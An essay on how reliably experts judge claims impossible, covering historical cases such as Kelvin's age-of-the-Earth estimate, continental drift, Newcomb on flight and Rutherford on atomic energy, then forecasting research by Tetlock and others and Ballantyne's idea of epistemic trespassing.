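In 1775, the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced a formal policy that it would no longer examine any claimed perpetual motion machine or any proposed solution to three ancient geometry problems. The most popular of these problems was squaring the circle, which means using only a straightedge and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle.

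Nobody had yet proved that squaring the circle was impossible. In the 1760s Johann Lambert had shown that π is irrational (not a ratio of whole numbers), but that didn't settle the question, because a straightedge and compass can construct some irrational lengths, such as √2. Ferdinand von Lindemann completed the proof in 1882. The Academy did say that perpetual motion was absolutely impossible, arguing that a force cannot produce an effect greater than its cause, but physicists did not establish the general conservation of energy until the 1840s.

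The Academy justified its decision mainly by its experience of earlier submissions. Its members had read many circle-squarings over the years and found none that worked, and most of the people who sent them did not understand the problem. This made p very small for the next submission, whether or not a solution existed. Reading submissions also took time from other work. The Academy thought that its attention encouraged people to waste their lives on these problems, and said that the search for perpetual motion had ruined more than one family.

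These are good reasons, but they depend on facts about the submissions as well as on the claim. Shechtman's result had no comparable record of failure, and it came from a trained specialist using a standard instrument. Rejecting it only because it contradicted a theorem would have been a much worse decision, even for someone who thought it was probably wrong.

The main drawback of refusing to examine a claim is that mistakes become harder to discover. If the Academy had been wrong about perpetual motion, examining a working machine would have been the best way to find out, but it had promised not to do so. After 1775 it also could not treat the lack of successful submissions as further evidence for its view. An institution can reduce this problem by saying in advance what would make it look again, such as a machine that has run for a year under independent supervision, or a result that two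 unconnected laboratories have reproduced.

The Academy also limited the damage by refusing only to read submissions. Mathematicians remained free to study whether anyone could square the circle, and a century later one of them settled the question. With cold fusion, the research itself became disreputable, and for thirty years few scientists outside a small group of believers would risk their careers on it.

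## How have past expert verdicts of impossibility turned out?

The Paris Academy's verdict that squaring the circle is impossible still stands, but most crystallographers gave up their verdict against fivefold symmetry within a few years. Lists of failed verdicts often also include those about the age of the Earth, continental drift, aircraft and atomic energy. We know enough about the reasoning in each case to identify the false premise.

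### The age of the Earth

Many British geologists of the mid-nineteenth century assumed the Earth had been much as it is now for an immense and perhaps unlimited time. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought this conflicted with thermodynamics. Mines get hotter with depth, so the Earth must be losing heat, and it cannot have done so forever without changing.

Thomson, in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), used this heat loss to estimate a date. He supposed that the Earth began as solid rock at a uniform temperature, T degrees hotter than today's surface, and that the surface then cooled at once and stayed cool. Heat from the interior could escape only by conduction. The calculation has three steps:

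1. Conduction cools a solid from the outside inwards, and takes four times as long to reach twice the depth. After a time t, the cooled layer has an effective thickness of √(πkt), where k is the rock's thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly temperature differences even out.
2. The temperature rises by T across this layer, so the temperature gradient at the surface is G = T/√(πkt).
3. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives t = T²/(πkG²).

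Kelvin set T at 7,000°F, roughly the accepted melting temperature of rock. Measurements near Edinburgh gave him a k of 400 square feet per year, and the usual estimate of G was 1°F for every 50 feet of depth. T/G is then 350,000 feet, and t is 350,000²/(400π), or about 97 million years. Kelvin reported 98 million.

He set wide limits of 20 million and 400 million years, because halving the gradient quadruples the Earth's calculated age and measured gradients ranged from 1/110 to 1/15 of a degree per foot. He also considered whether chemical reactions might be heating the interior, and called this extremely improbable but not absolutely impossible. He later became more confident, and *On the Age of the World* (1895) reports that he had reduced his estimate to about 24 million years.

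The engineer John Perry, once Kelvin's assistant, published the most important objection in 1895. He accepted Kelvin's arithmetic but questioned the assumption that heat moves as slowly through the deep interior as it does near the surface. If hot rock circulates by convection, it keeps bringing heat to the bottom of a thin outer layer. That layer doesn't thicken, so the temperature gradient at the surface stays steep for much longer. Perry calculated that with a solid outer layer 50 kilometres thick, the measured gradients would fit any age up to two or three billion years. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter, American Scientist, 2007) retells the dispute.

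A rough calculation with Kelvin's own figures gives a similar answer. His gradient was about 36°C per kilometre, which across a 50-kilometre lid implies an interior at about 1,800°C today. His starting temperature was about 3,900°C. A well-mixed interior under such a lid cools at a rate proportional to its temperature, so the time it needs is

t = (RL/3k) × ln(3,900/1,800)

where R is the Earth's radius and L the thickness of the lid. With k at 37 square metres per year, this gives about 2.2 billion years.

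Kelvin had reasons for thinking the Earth's interior was solid. Experiments suggested that molten rock shrinks by about 20 per cent when it freezes, so an early crust would have sunk, and he had argued that the Earth as a whole was more rigid than glass. Perry replied that rock might be rigid over short periods and still flow over a billion years, like cobbler's wax. Kelvin himself had put a layer of this wax on water, with corks underneath and bullets on top, and within a year the corks had risen through it and the bullets had sunk. Perry had also suggested that hot rock might conduct heat better than cold rock. Kelvin's reply, in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, opens with new measurements against that idea, but they did not affect Perry's argument from convection.

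Knowing about radioactivity would have changed Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age very little, although a popular explanation for his error is that he did not know about it. Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde showed in 1903 that radioactivity releases heat, and it supplies about half the heat that now leaves the Earth, but most of it is too deep to make much difference to Kelvin's calculation. In 100 million years conduction can draw heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so, about 5 per cent of the volume of the mantle, the thick layer of rock above the Earth's core. If radioactive elements were spread evenly through the mantle, including them would raise Kelvin's estimate by only about 5 per cent. American Scientist reports that a detailed calculation with a realistic distribution also leaves the estimate almost unchanged.

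Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, also identifies the neglect of convection as Kelvin's main error. He points out that Kelvin could have estimated the Earth's age by dividing its total heat by its rate of heat loss. This gives around ten billion years with modern figures. With Kelvin's own figures it gives about six billion, much closer to the true age of 4.5 billion years than the estimate Kelvin published.

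Conservation of energy and the theory of conduction were sound. The third premise failed because the Earth is not a rigid body that cools only by conduction. Kelvin had also estimated that the Sun could have shone for no more than 100 million years, and the rough agreement between the two figures probably made him more confident in both. The argument about the Sun failed at the fourth premise, because the Sun had another source of energy, nuclear fusion.

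Kelvin was right, however, that the Earth's age had a limit. In 1865 he argued in *The "Doctrine of Uniformity" in Geology Briefly Refuted* that the Earth could not have lost heat at its present rate for 20 billion years. That argument depends on the total amount of heat, not on how it reaches the surface, and its conclusion has held. In 1867 the geologist Andrew Ramsay told him that geological history might have lasted ten billion years, which we now know is too long.

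### Continental drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in the 1910s that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. He pointed to matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of oceans, and to signs that continents had passed through different climates. He was less sure what had moved them. He suggested two possible causes, the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon and the "pole-flight force", a weak push towards the equator caused by the Earth's slightly flattened shape.

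Harold Jeffreys, a leading geophysicist at Cambridge, rejected continental drift in a 1924 textbook. According to Linda Hall Library's *Harold Jeffreys* (2020), he called it "impossible" because a small force cannot push a continent across the sea floor, especially if the floor resists strongly enough to raise mountains. Holmes reports in *Radioactivity and Earth movements* that the tidal force would have to be ten billion times stronger to move continents as the theory required, and would then stop the Earth's rotation in about a year. He puts the pole-flight force, which pushes continents toward the equator, at no more than about 500 pascals, the pressure under five centimetres of water. A mountain range four kilometres high presses on the rock beneath it with about 100 million pascals.

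These figures were a good reason to reject the forces Wegener proposed, but not to conclude that the continents had stayed where they were. That conclusion also required the fourth premise, that no other force could have moved them. Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, suggested such a force around 1930. He argued that radioactivity produces more heat inside the Earth than conduction can remove, so the rock below the crust circulates and carries the continents with it.

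Geophysicists objected that earthquake waves travel through this rock as they would through a rigid solid. Holmes replied that the waves show that the rock is rigid, not that it is crystalline, and that it could still flow. Like Perry, he distinguished how rock responds to a brief disturbance from how it responds to a force that lasts for millions of years. Scandinavia was still rising after the ice that once weighed it down had melted, which was direct evidence of such flow.

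Jeffreys then relied on a different principle, his law of rock deformation. According to this law, rock under a constant force deforms more and more slowly, so steady convection is impossible. In a 1965 contribution to a *Discussion*, he defended the law but acknowledged that he was applying it far beyond the range of periods in his data, which came from the fading of earthquake waves and of a 14-month wobble in the Earth's rotation. Continental drift takes around a hundred million times as long as the wobble. The argument failed at the second premise, because the law did not hold over such times. As late as 1974, according to Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift*, critics cited the law as "fatal" to convection in the mantle.

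Most geologists who rejected drift were not relying only on Jeffreys. Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, says that the usual explanation, the lack of a known mechanism, is false. Scientists debated several mechanisms, and many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause. Opposition was strongest in the United States, where she identifies three other reasons:

- American geologists thought good science meant weighing several hypotheses against the evidence, and Wegener seemed to have settled on one and then looked for support.
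- Drift conflicted with a model in which mountains float because the rock beneath them is less dense. Surveyors had used this model to predict gravity across the United States very accurately.
- Geologists interpreted the past by comparing it with the present. For example, they used fossil animals to identify ancient climate zones, and they feared that moving continents would make such comparisons unreliable.

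Only the conflict with the floating-mountain model could have shown that drift was false. But the model's success was weaker evidence than it seemed, because mountains could also float on deep roots of light crust, as a rival model proposed. The other objections justified asking Wegener for better evidence, but not calling his theory impossible. *American Intransigence* (2007) also disputes the common view that papers given at a 1926 symposium in New York justified rejecting every form of drift.

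Opponents still had to explain the matching fossils. In 1933 two American geologists proposed that narrow land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk. Oreskes notes that the only evidence for most of these bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain, but the idea was popular. In the 1950s British researchers revived drift by finding that magnetism in old rocks recorded movement relative to the magnetic poles. By 1966 magnetic stripes on the ocean floor had confirmed that the floor spreads outwards from underwater ridges. Within a few years most geologists accepted that the continents move, typically by a few centimetres a year, though Jeffreys never did.

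### Heavier-than-air flight

Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer of his time, argued against practical aircraft in essays published in 1901 and 1903. He imagined two flying machines of the same design, one twice as long, wide and high as the other. The larger machine has eight times the volume, and therefore eight times the weight, but only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing must support twice as much weight. By this reasoning, a design that works for a bird may fail once it is large enough to carry a person.

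The geometry is correct. A house sparrow weighs about 28 grams and has about 90 square centimetres of wing, so each square metre of wing carries roughly 3 kilograms. The Wright brothers' first powered aircraft weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot. A sparrow enlarged to that weight would be 23 times as long and have less than five square metres of wing, so each square metre would carry about 72 kilograms.

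Newcomb's comparison enlarged a sparrow without changing its shape or materials, but a designer can change both. The Wrights stretched cloth over light wooden frames and braced them with wire, which gave them 47 square metres of wing for the same weight. Each square metre carried only about 7 kilograms.

It also left out speed. A wing's lift increases with the square of its speed, so a machine with twice the load on each square metre can stay up by flying about 1.41 times as fast, which takes more power. A machine of the same shape but eight times as heavy needs about 11.3 times the power, so its engine must deliver 41 per cent more power per kilogram. Size therefore makes flight harder, but how much harder depends on the engine. A loaded Boeing 747 weighs over a thousand times as much as the Wrights' aircraft and has only about eleven times the wing area. It flies because its engines can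 push it much faster.

The Wrights made their first powered flights on 17 December 1903, eight weeks after Newcomb's second essay appeared, and less than two years later they flew 39 kilometres without landing. Newcomb had limited his verdict to "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force", and allowed that new discoveries might make flight practical. Even this narrower verdict was wrong, because the Wrights used wood, cotton, steel wire and a petrol engine, all familiar at the time. The third premise was false because a practical aircraft did not have to be a scaled-up copy of a smaller flying thing.

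### Atomic energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke at a scientific meeting in Leicester. *The Times* reported the next day that he had called breaking up atoms a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy, and had said that anyone who looked for a source of power in it was "talking moonshine".

He had good evidence about the method then in use. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in his laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, far more than the energy of the proton that caused it. But even with half a million electron volts of energy, only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. So the experimenters had to supply about 50 trillion electron volts for every 17 million they got back, roughly three million times as much.

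Rutherford may have meant only that this method would never produce useful power. According to *The Times*, he made the remark while discussing such experiments. In a lecture three years later, he said that slow neutrons opened new possibilities if someone could produce them in quantity without using much energy. Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, recalled that Rutherford had privately advised him to keep an eye on nuclear research because it might one day matter for defence. If Rutherford meant only this method, his opinion was defensible but the newspaper's version of it was far too broad. His opinion may also have changed after 1933.

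The report annoyed the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who read it in London. He later said that the answer came to him that month as he crossed a street. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could cause two more. After 80 doublings, a single round would include about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium, and the energy needed to produce the first neutron would be negligible compared with the energy released.

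Szilard had found a gap in the argument, but he had not shown that atomic power was possible. He did not know of an element that behaved this way, and his early candidates, including beryllium, did not work. In Betz's terms, atomic power in 1933 was merely articulated. That changed after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium. Within months Szilard and others showed that each split releases more than one new neutron on average, and in December 1942 a team in Chicago ran the first reactor. The broad verdict failed at the fourth premise, because there was another way to get energy from atoms. The narrow verdict still holds for the kind of experiment Cockcroft and Walton performed.

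### Clarke's law

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected cases like these in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In what became known as his first law, he wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist is "almost certainly right" when he says that something is possible, but "very probably wrong" when he says that it is impossible.

He distinguished two kinds of mistake. In a *failure of nerve*, experts have the relevant facts but do not accept what they imply. His examples included Newcomb and A. W. Bickerton, a chemist who argued in 1926 that no rocket could leave the Earth. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. Both figures are about right, but a rocket burns most of its fuel early, so most of the fuel never has to escape the Earth's gravity.

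A *failure of imagination* occurs when experts reason well from the known facts but do not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's examples included Rutherford and the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that the light from a glowing substance identifies the elements in it, and astronomers soon applied this to starlight.

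The two mistakes need different remedies. Other specialists can find a failure of nerve straight away by checking the argument's assumptions, as Perry did with Kelvin's. A failure of imagination may stay hidden until someone makes the discovery that exposes it, so the only protection is to limit the verdict to what is known. The same verdict can contain both mistakes. Kelvin could not have known about fusion in the Sun, but he could have taken convection in the Earth more seriously.

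In all four cases the general principle was true, but experts misapplied it. Sometimes the principle itself is false. Until 1957 most physicists believed that the laws of nature treat left and right alike, and Wolfgang Pauli was ready to bet a large sum on it. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues then found that radioactive cobalt nuclei emit more electrons in one direction relative to their spin than in the other, which showed that the principle was false.

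### Selection bias

Clarke's cases show that eminent scientists can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not that they are "very probably wrong", because he chose cases in which they were wrong. Failed verdicts also make good stories, and people retell them for decades, as they now retell Rutherford's in arguments about AI, while few remember the experts who rejected something that never worked.

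Suppose experts issue 1,000 verdicts of impossibility and 20 turn out to be wrong. If later writers remember half of the wrong verdicts but only one in a thousand of the right ones, their list will contain ten wrong verdicts and about one right one. A reader who trusted the list would think about 90 per cent of the experts' verdicts were wrong, although the true figure is 2 per cent.

Correct rejections are easy to find. In 1907 Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, rejected the astronomer Percival Lowell's claim that intelligent beings had built canals on Mars. Wallace argued that the planet was too cold and its air too thin, and that water in open canals would evaporate long before it reached its destination. Spacecraft later found no canals and showed that the planet was even less hospitable than he had supposed.

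In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported a thick, unusually stable form of water, later called polywater. Richard Feynman is said to have objected that if it existed, some animal would have evolved to drink ordinary water, excrete polywater, and live on the energy released. By 1973 Boris Deryagin, polywater's main proponent, had conceded that the samples' strange properties came from impurities.

A more recent example is the EmDrive, a closed metal cone filled with microwaves. Its inventor, Roger Shawyer, claimed it could push itself forward without expelling anything. Physicists objected that this would violate conservation of momentum. In 2016 a NASA group reported a thrust of about 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt. In 2021 Martin Tajmar's group in Dresden saw a similar effect and traced it to the equipment warming up and shifting slightly on its mounting.

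These examples are no more representative than Clarke's, because they were chosen for the opposite reason. They show only that it is possible to compile a long list of either kind.

### What a systematic count would need

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how often scientists' verdicts of impossibility have failed. The nearest figures are for other kinds of prediction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that about 15 per cent of the political events his experts had called impossible, or nearly so, happened anyway. But those forecasts had a time limit and rarely rested on anything like a law of nature. Other researchers have checked old predictions about technology, most of which were predictions that something *would* happen.

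To produce a useful count, researchers would have to choose verdicts without regard to how they turned out. They could, for instance, take every statement that something is impossible from a fixed set of journals and textbooks published between 1850 and 1950. They would also have to record each verdict's scope before looking up the outcome, because Rutherford's remark, for example, might count as a failure if read broadly and a success if read narrowly. Ideally, one group would classify the wording and the grounds, and another would judge the outcomes.

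Judging the outcomes would be difficult because some verdicts that look correct today may fail later. The researchers could allow for this by reporting how many verdicts had failed after 25, 50 and 100 years. They would also have to count a repeated verdict only once, even if a patent office had used it to reject a thousand perpetual motion machines.

Finally, the count would need enough verdicts of each type. If none of 30 independent verdicts has failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 verdicts without a failure. An average over all types would not help much, because a verdict based on conservation of energy is probably much more reliable than one based on the lack of a known mechanism.

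## Do specialists judge neighbouring fields reliably?

Several of the failed verdicts came from scientists judging matters partly outside their own field. Kelvin, a physicist, set limits on the age of rocks that geologists studied, and Pauling, a chemist, dismissed a result from electron microscopy. But people remember these cases, like Clarke's, because they went wrong, so they are poor evidence that specialists become unreliable outside their own subject. A fairer test is to ask many experts about questions inside and outside their fields, record the answers, and wait to see what happens. In such a test, a person is a *specialist* on questions inside their own field and a *generalist* on the others.

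### Tetlock's study of political experts

Philip Tetlock began the largest test of this kind in the 1980s and reported it in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) reports that he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and asked them about regions and topics inside and outside their expertise. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts.

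In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock usually asked forecasters questions with three possible answers, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Forecasters divided ten points among the answers according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock then measured their calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so events given a 10 per cent chance should happen about 10 per cent of the time. *Discrimination* is the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still discriminate badly, for instance by giving every event a probability equal to the average rate at which such events happen.

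Most of the experts had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years of experience. They did better than a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates. But specialists were barely more accurate than well-informed generalists, if at all, and both groups did poorly compared with simple statistical rules. Collins reports that knowing a subject increased people's confidence more than their accuracy.

These experts therefore lost little accuracy when they judged questions outside their field, but only because they had little advantage inside it. The fields were also closely related. An expert on one region judging another already knows a good deal about how governments and economies work, which is more than most physicists know about biology.

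How the experts thought affected their accuracy more than what they had studied. Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's distinction between "hedgehogs", who interpret everything through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories. Foxes forecast better, and when events surprised them, they revised their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount Bayes' rule required, compared with 19 per cent for hedgehogs. Someone who rejects a claim because of a single principle is reasoning like a hedgehog. This is risky when the principle is a theory of politics, but much less so when it is the conservation of energy.

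### The events that experts called impossible

The study's best-known result is that about 15 per cent of the events experts had more or less ruled out happened anyway. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), by the journalist David Epstein, describes these as events the experts had declared "impossible or nearly impossible". A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, gives the same figure for events with "little or no chance", and adds that about 27 per cent of the supposed sure things did not happen.

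The difference in wording matters because Tetlock's scale went up in steps of 10 percentage points. A forecaster who thought an event had a 3 per cent chance had to choose 0 or 10 per cent, so a zero didn't have to mean that the forecaster thought the event was impossible. If forecasters rounded to the nearest step, a zero meant a chance below 5 per cent, and the 15 per cent of these events that happened was at least three times what they expected. If "nearly impossible" also included forecasts of 10 per cent, the experts' error was smaller.

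The experts were also overconfident about events they thought likely. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that when they were 90 per cent confident something would happen, it did about 70 per cent of the time.

Tetlock has also warned against making too much of these results. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. They deny that the book showed experts to be no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, a comparison still made in, for example, Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. During the Brexit debate, the British politician Michael Gove cited the book as a reason to doubt experts who predicted harm from leaving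 the European Union. Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*.

Some of the disagreement about chimpanzees probably comes from the choice of measure. Tschoegl and Armstrong report that forecasters often did worse than someone who assumed that all three outcomes were equally likely. Such a person avoids the worst calibration errors because they never call anything impossible, but they have no discrimination, so they can't say which of two governments is more likely to fall.

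### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock had also put longer-range questions to smaller groups, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power, with evidence of at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Researchers could score all the answers in 2022.

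Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| | Nuclear weapons: specialists | Nuclear weapons: others | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
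| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |
| Forecasts below 50% that proved wrong | 2% | 4% | 9% | 10% |

A forecaster who knew how often change would occur, and gave every case that probability, would have scored about 0.08 on nuclear weapons and 0.13 on borders. Everyone beat those scores, but specialists had a clear advantage only on nuclear weapons. There they had about half as many false alarms and half as many missed changes as non-specialists, so their advantage did not come simply from predicting change more often.

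One plausible reason is that building nuclear weapons has physical requirements, while secession has no comparable ones. A country needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes years to make and requires equipment that specialists know how to look for. Specialists therefore have good grounds for ruling out that some countries will build a weapon in the next five years.

The evidence is thin, however. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status in the period, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on how they judged those three. The first group had four nuclear specialists and the second had 11, and the researchers identified them by asking whether the subject had been a large part of their work. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance.

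In 1997 the nuclear specialists in the same study put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and the others put it at 13 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, where a higher score is worse. Tetlock and colleagues point out that specialists will score worse whenever they dismiss a risk more firmly than other people do and the event then occurs. A good record on events that did not happen is therefore weak evidence that the specialists were right to dismiss them.

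Many of the forecasters also underestimated how quickly a risk adds up. If an event has probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 20 per cent chance every five years compounds to 67 per cent over 25 years, and a 1 per cent chance every year compounds to 63 per cent over a century. When people gave an event a 10 per cent chance or more in the first five years, their estimates for later dates were usually lower than compounding implies. The same mistake can lead people to conclude that something very unlikely this year will never happen.

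### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people who had forecast unusually accurately in earlier tournaments but had no special knowledge of the topic. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the results.

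Experts answering questions in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow changes.

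The results were different for the questions on AI. Four of these were about scores on tests that AI researchers use to measure progress: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice exams in many subjects (MMLU), reading comprehension of long texts (QuALITY), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

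| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The AI experts may have come closer partly because they were optimistic about their own technology. Climate experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about theirs, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was about 0.01 million. Four AI questions are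 too few to show how much of the AI experts' success came from knowledge and how much from optimism.

In the tournament, forecasters who were accurate in the short term didn't agree about the distant future. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so a good record over three years doesn't show whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

### Predicting experiments and recognising invented terms

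Political events depend on many accidents, which might hide a specialist's advantage. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope avoided this problem in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018) by asking for forecasts of a controlled experiment. Online workers had ten minutes to alternate between pressing two keys as many times as they could, and different groups received different payments or encouragement. DellaVigna and Pope told 208 academics how three of the groups had done and asked them to predict the results of 15 others.

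The academics' average forecast was close to the results and beat 96 per cent of the individual academics. Their rank, number of citations, field and experience with this kind of experiment did not predict who would be more accurate. As a group, they predicted the size of the effects better than students and other non-experts did, but were no better at ranking the treatments from least to most effective. Even in a controlled setting, averaging the forecasts improved accuracy much more than coming from a particular one of these neighbouring disciplines did.

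Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) tested whether people can tell where their knowledge ends. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, they asked 100 people how much they knew about personal finance and how familiar they were with 15 financial terms, three of which were made up, such as "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more knowledge they claimed of the made-up terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. Warning people that some terms were fictitious did not weaken this link. In another experiment, the researchers raised some people's opinion of their own geographical knowledge, and those people then claimed to recognise more non-existent places.

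The participants were mostly ordinary volunteers rather than specialists, and the effect was limited to the subject they thought they knew. For example, people who thought they knew a lot of biology claimed to know invented biological terms in particular. The study therefore suggests a danger for specialists who regard the neighbouring field as part of their own, but it does not show that confidence in one field spreads to every other.

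### When to trust a specialist's intuition

Psychologists once disagreed sharply about expert intuition. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in human judgement, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions within seconds and can't explain how. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust when two conditions are met. There must be stable connections between the signs a person can notice and what happens next. The person must also have had a long time to learn those connections, with prompt, clear feedback.

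Fire commanders and experienced nurses often meet both conditions, but long-range political forecasters do not, which fits Tetlock's results. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable, because people feel just as sure when they have had no chance to learn. The same professional can have reliable intuitions about some parts of a job and poor ones about others. A physicist may be very good at sensing that a calculation has gone wrong but have no comparable skill at predicting what engineers will build in thirty years.

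Verdicts of impossibility rarely meet the conditions for reliable judgement. Each one concerns something new, so the specialist has seldom judged many similar cases. Feedback is slow and often comes after the specialist has died. Comte, for example, died about two years before Kirchhoff and Bunsen showed how to find out what stars are made of. A specialist who is right gets no clear confirmation either, because something nobody has done yet may still be possible. AI researchers who answer surveys about when machines will match people have the same difficulty.

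There are exceptions where specialists can check their hunches. An engineer who thinks a beam can't carry a load can have it tested within days, and a mathematician who suspects a proof contains a mistake can look for it. After many such checks, their hunches become somewhat reliable.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, which an explicit exclusion argument doesn't have to rely on. Other people can check the argument's principle, the domain in which that principle is valid, and the description of the claimed thing. Specialists usually rely on intuition for the fourth premise, when they survey the known routes to a result and feel sure that there are no others. A lack of feedback does the most harm at this step.

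Forecasting studies test such verdicts only indirectly, since the forecasts have deadlines and seldom rest on a law of nature. The usual scores also barely distinguish "unlikely" from "impossible". If an event has a 5 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who gives it 5 per cent will have an average Brier score of 0.0475, and one who gives it zero will have 0.05. The difference is about a tenth of the gap between specialists and others on nuclear weapons. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning a probability of zero to something that happens, so Tetlock and colleagues had to replace every zero with 0.01 before they could use one.

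### Epistemic trespassing

The studies describe how well people judge, but philosophers have asked when an expert is entitled to judge. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) says that experts trespass when they pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Another is the biologist Richard Dawkins. Philosophers have criticised his writing on religion for missing the real issues. Philosophers trespass too. Reviewers accused Colin McGinn of writing a book about disgust without knowing the research on it.

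Ballantyne defines a field by its questions, and an expert as someone who has enough of the relevant evidence to answer them and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions are what he calls "hybridized", because answering them requires evidence or skills from more than one field. His example is the question of what caused the mass extinction that killed most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, which involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Experts who answer such a question from their own field alone are trespassing, often without noticing.

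He doesn't say that they should stay away. They may investigate a question in another field, and they may make conditional claims, such as "if the other field is right about this, then that follows". What they should not do is hold a confident opinion after recognising that they lack relevant evidence or skills, unless they have one of three defences:

1. The other field has no evidence or skills that bear on the question.
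2. Their own field's evidence settles it.
3. Their own skills transfer to the other field.

Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely work. Outsiders are bad at recognising when a field is worthless, and if someone's evidence had settled a question, the debate would probably have ended. He answers the third defence with research on how people transfer skills. In one classic experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light were better at adjusting their aim when an underwater target moved to a new depth, but the two tasks were very similar. Brazilian children who did arithmetic correctly while selling food in the street could not do similar problems on paper at school. When researchers asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain was, given that the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, about three quarters gave a number, transferring arithmetic to a problem it couldn't solve.

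In one study, professional historians judged documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other periods did better than high-school students. So skills can transfer to a neighbouring subject, though they are less reliable there. People working outside their field find it hard to tell how much less reliable, because they often lack the knowledge they would need to notice their mistakes.

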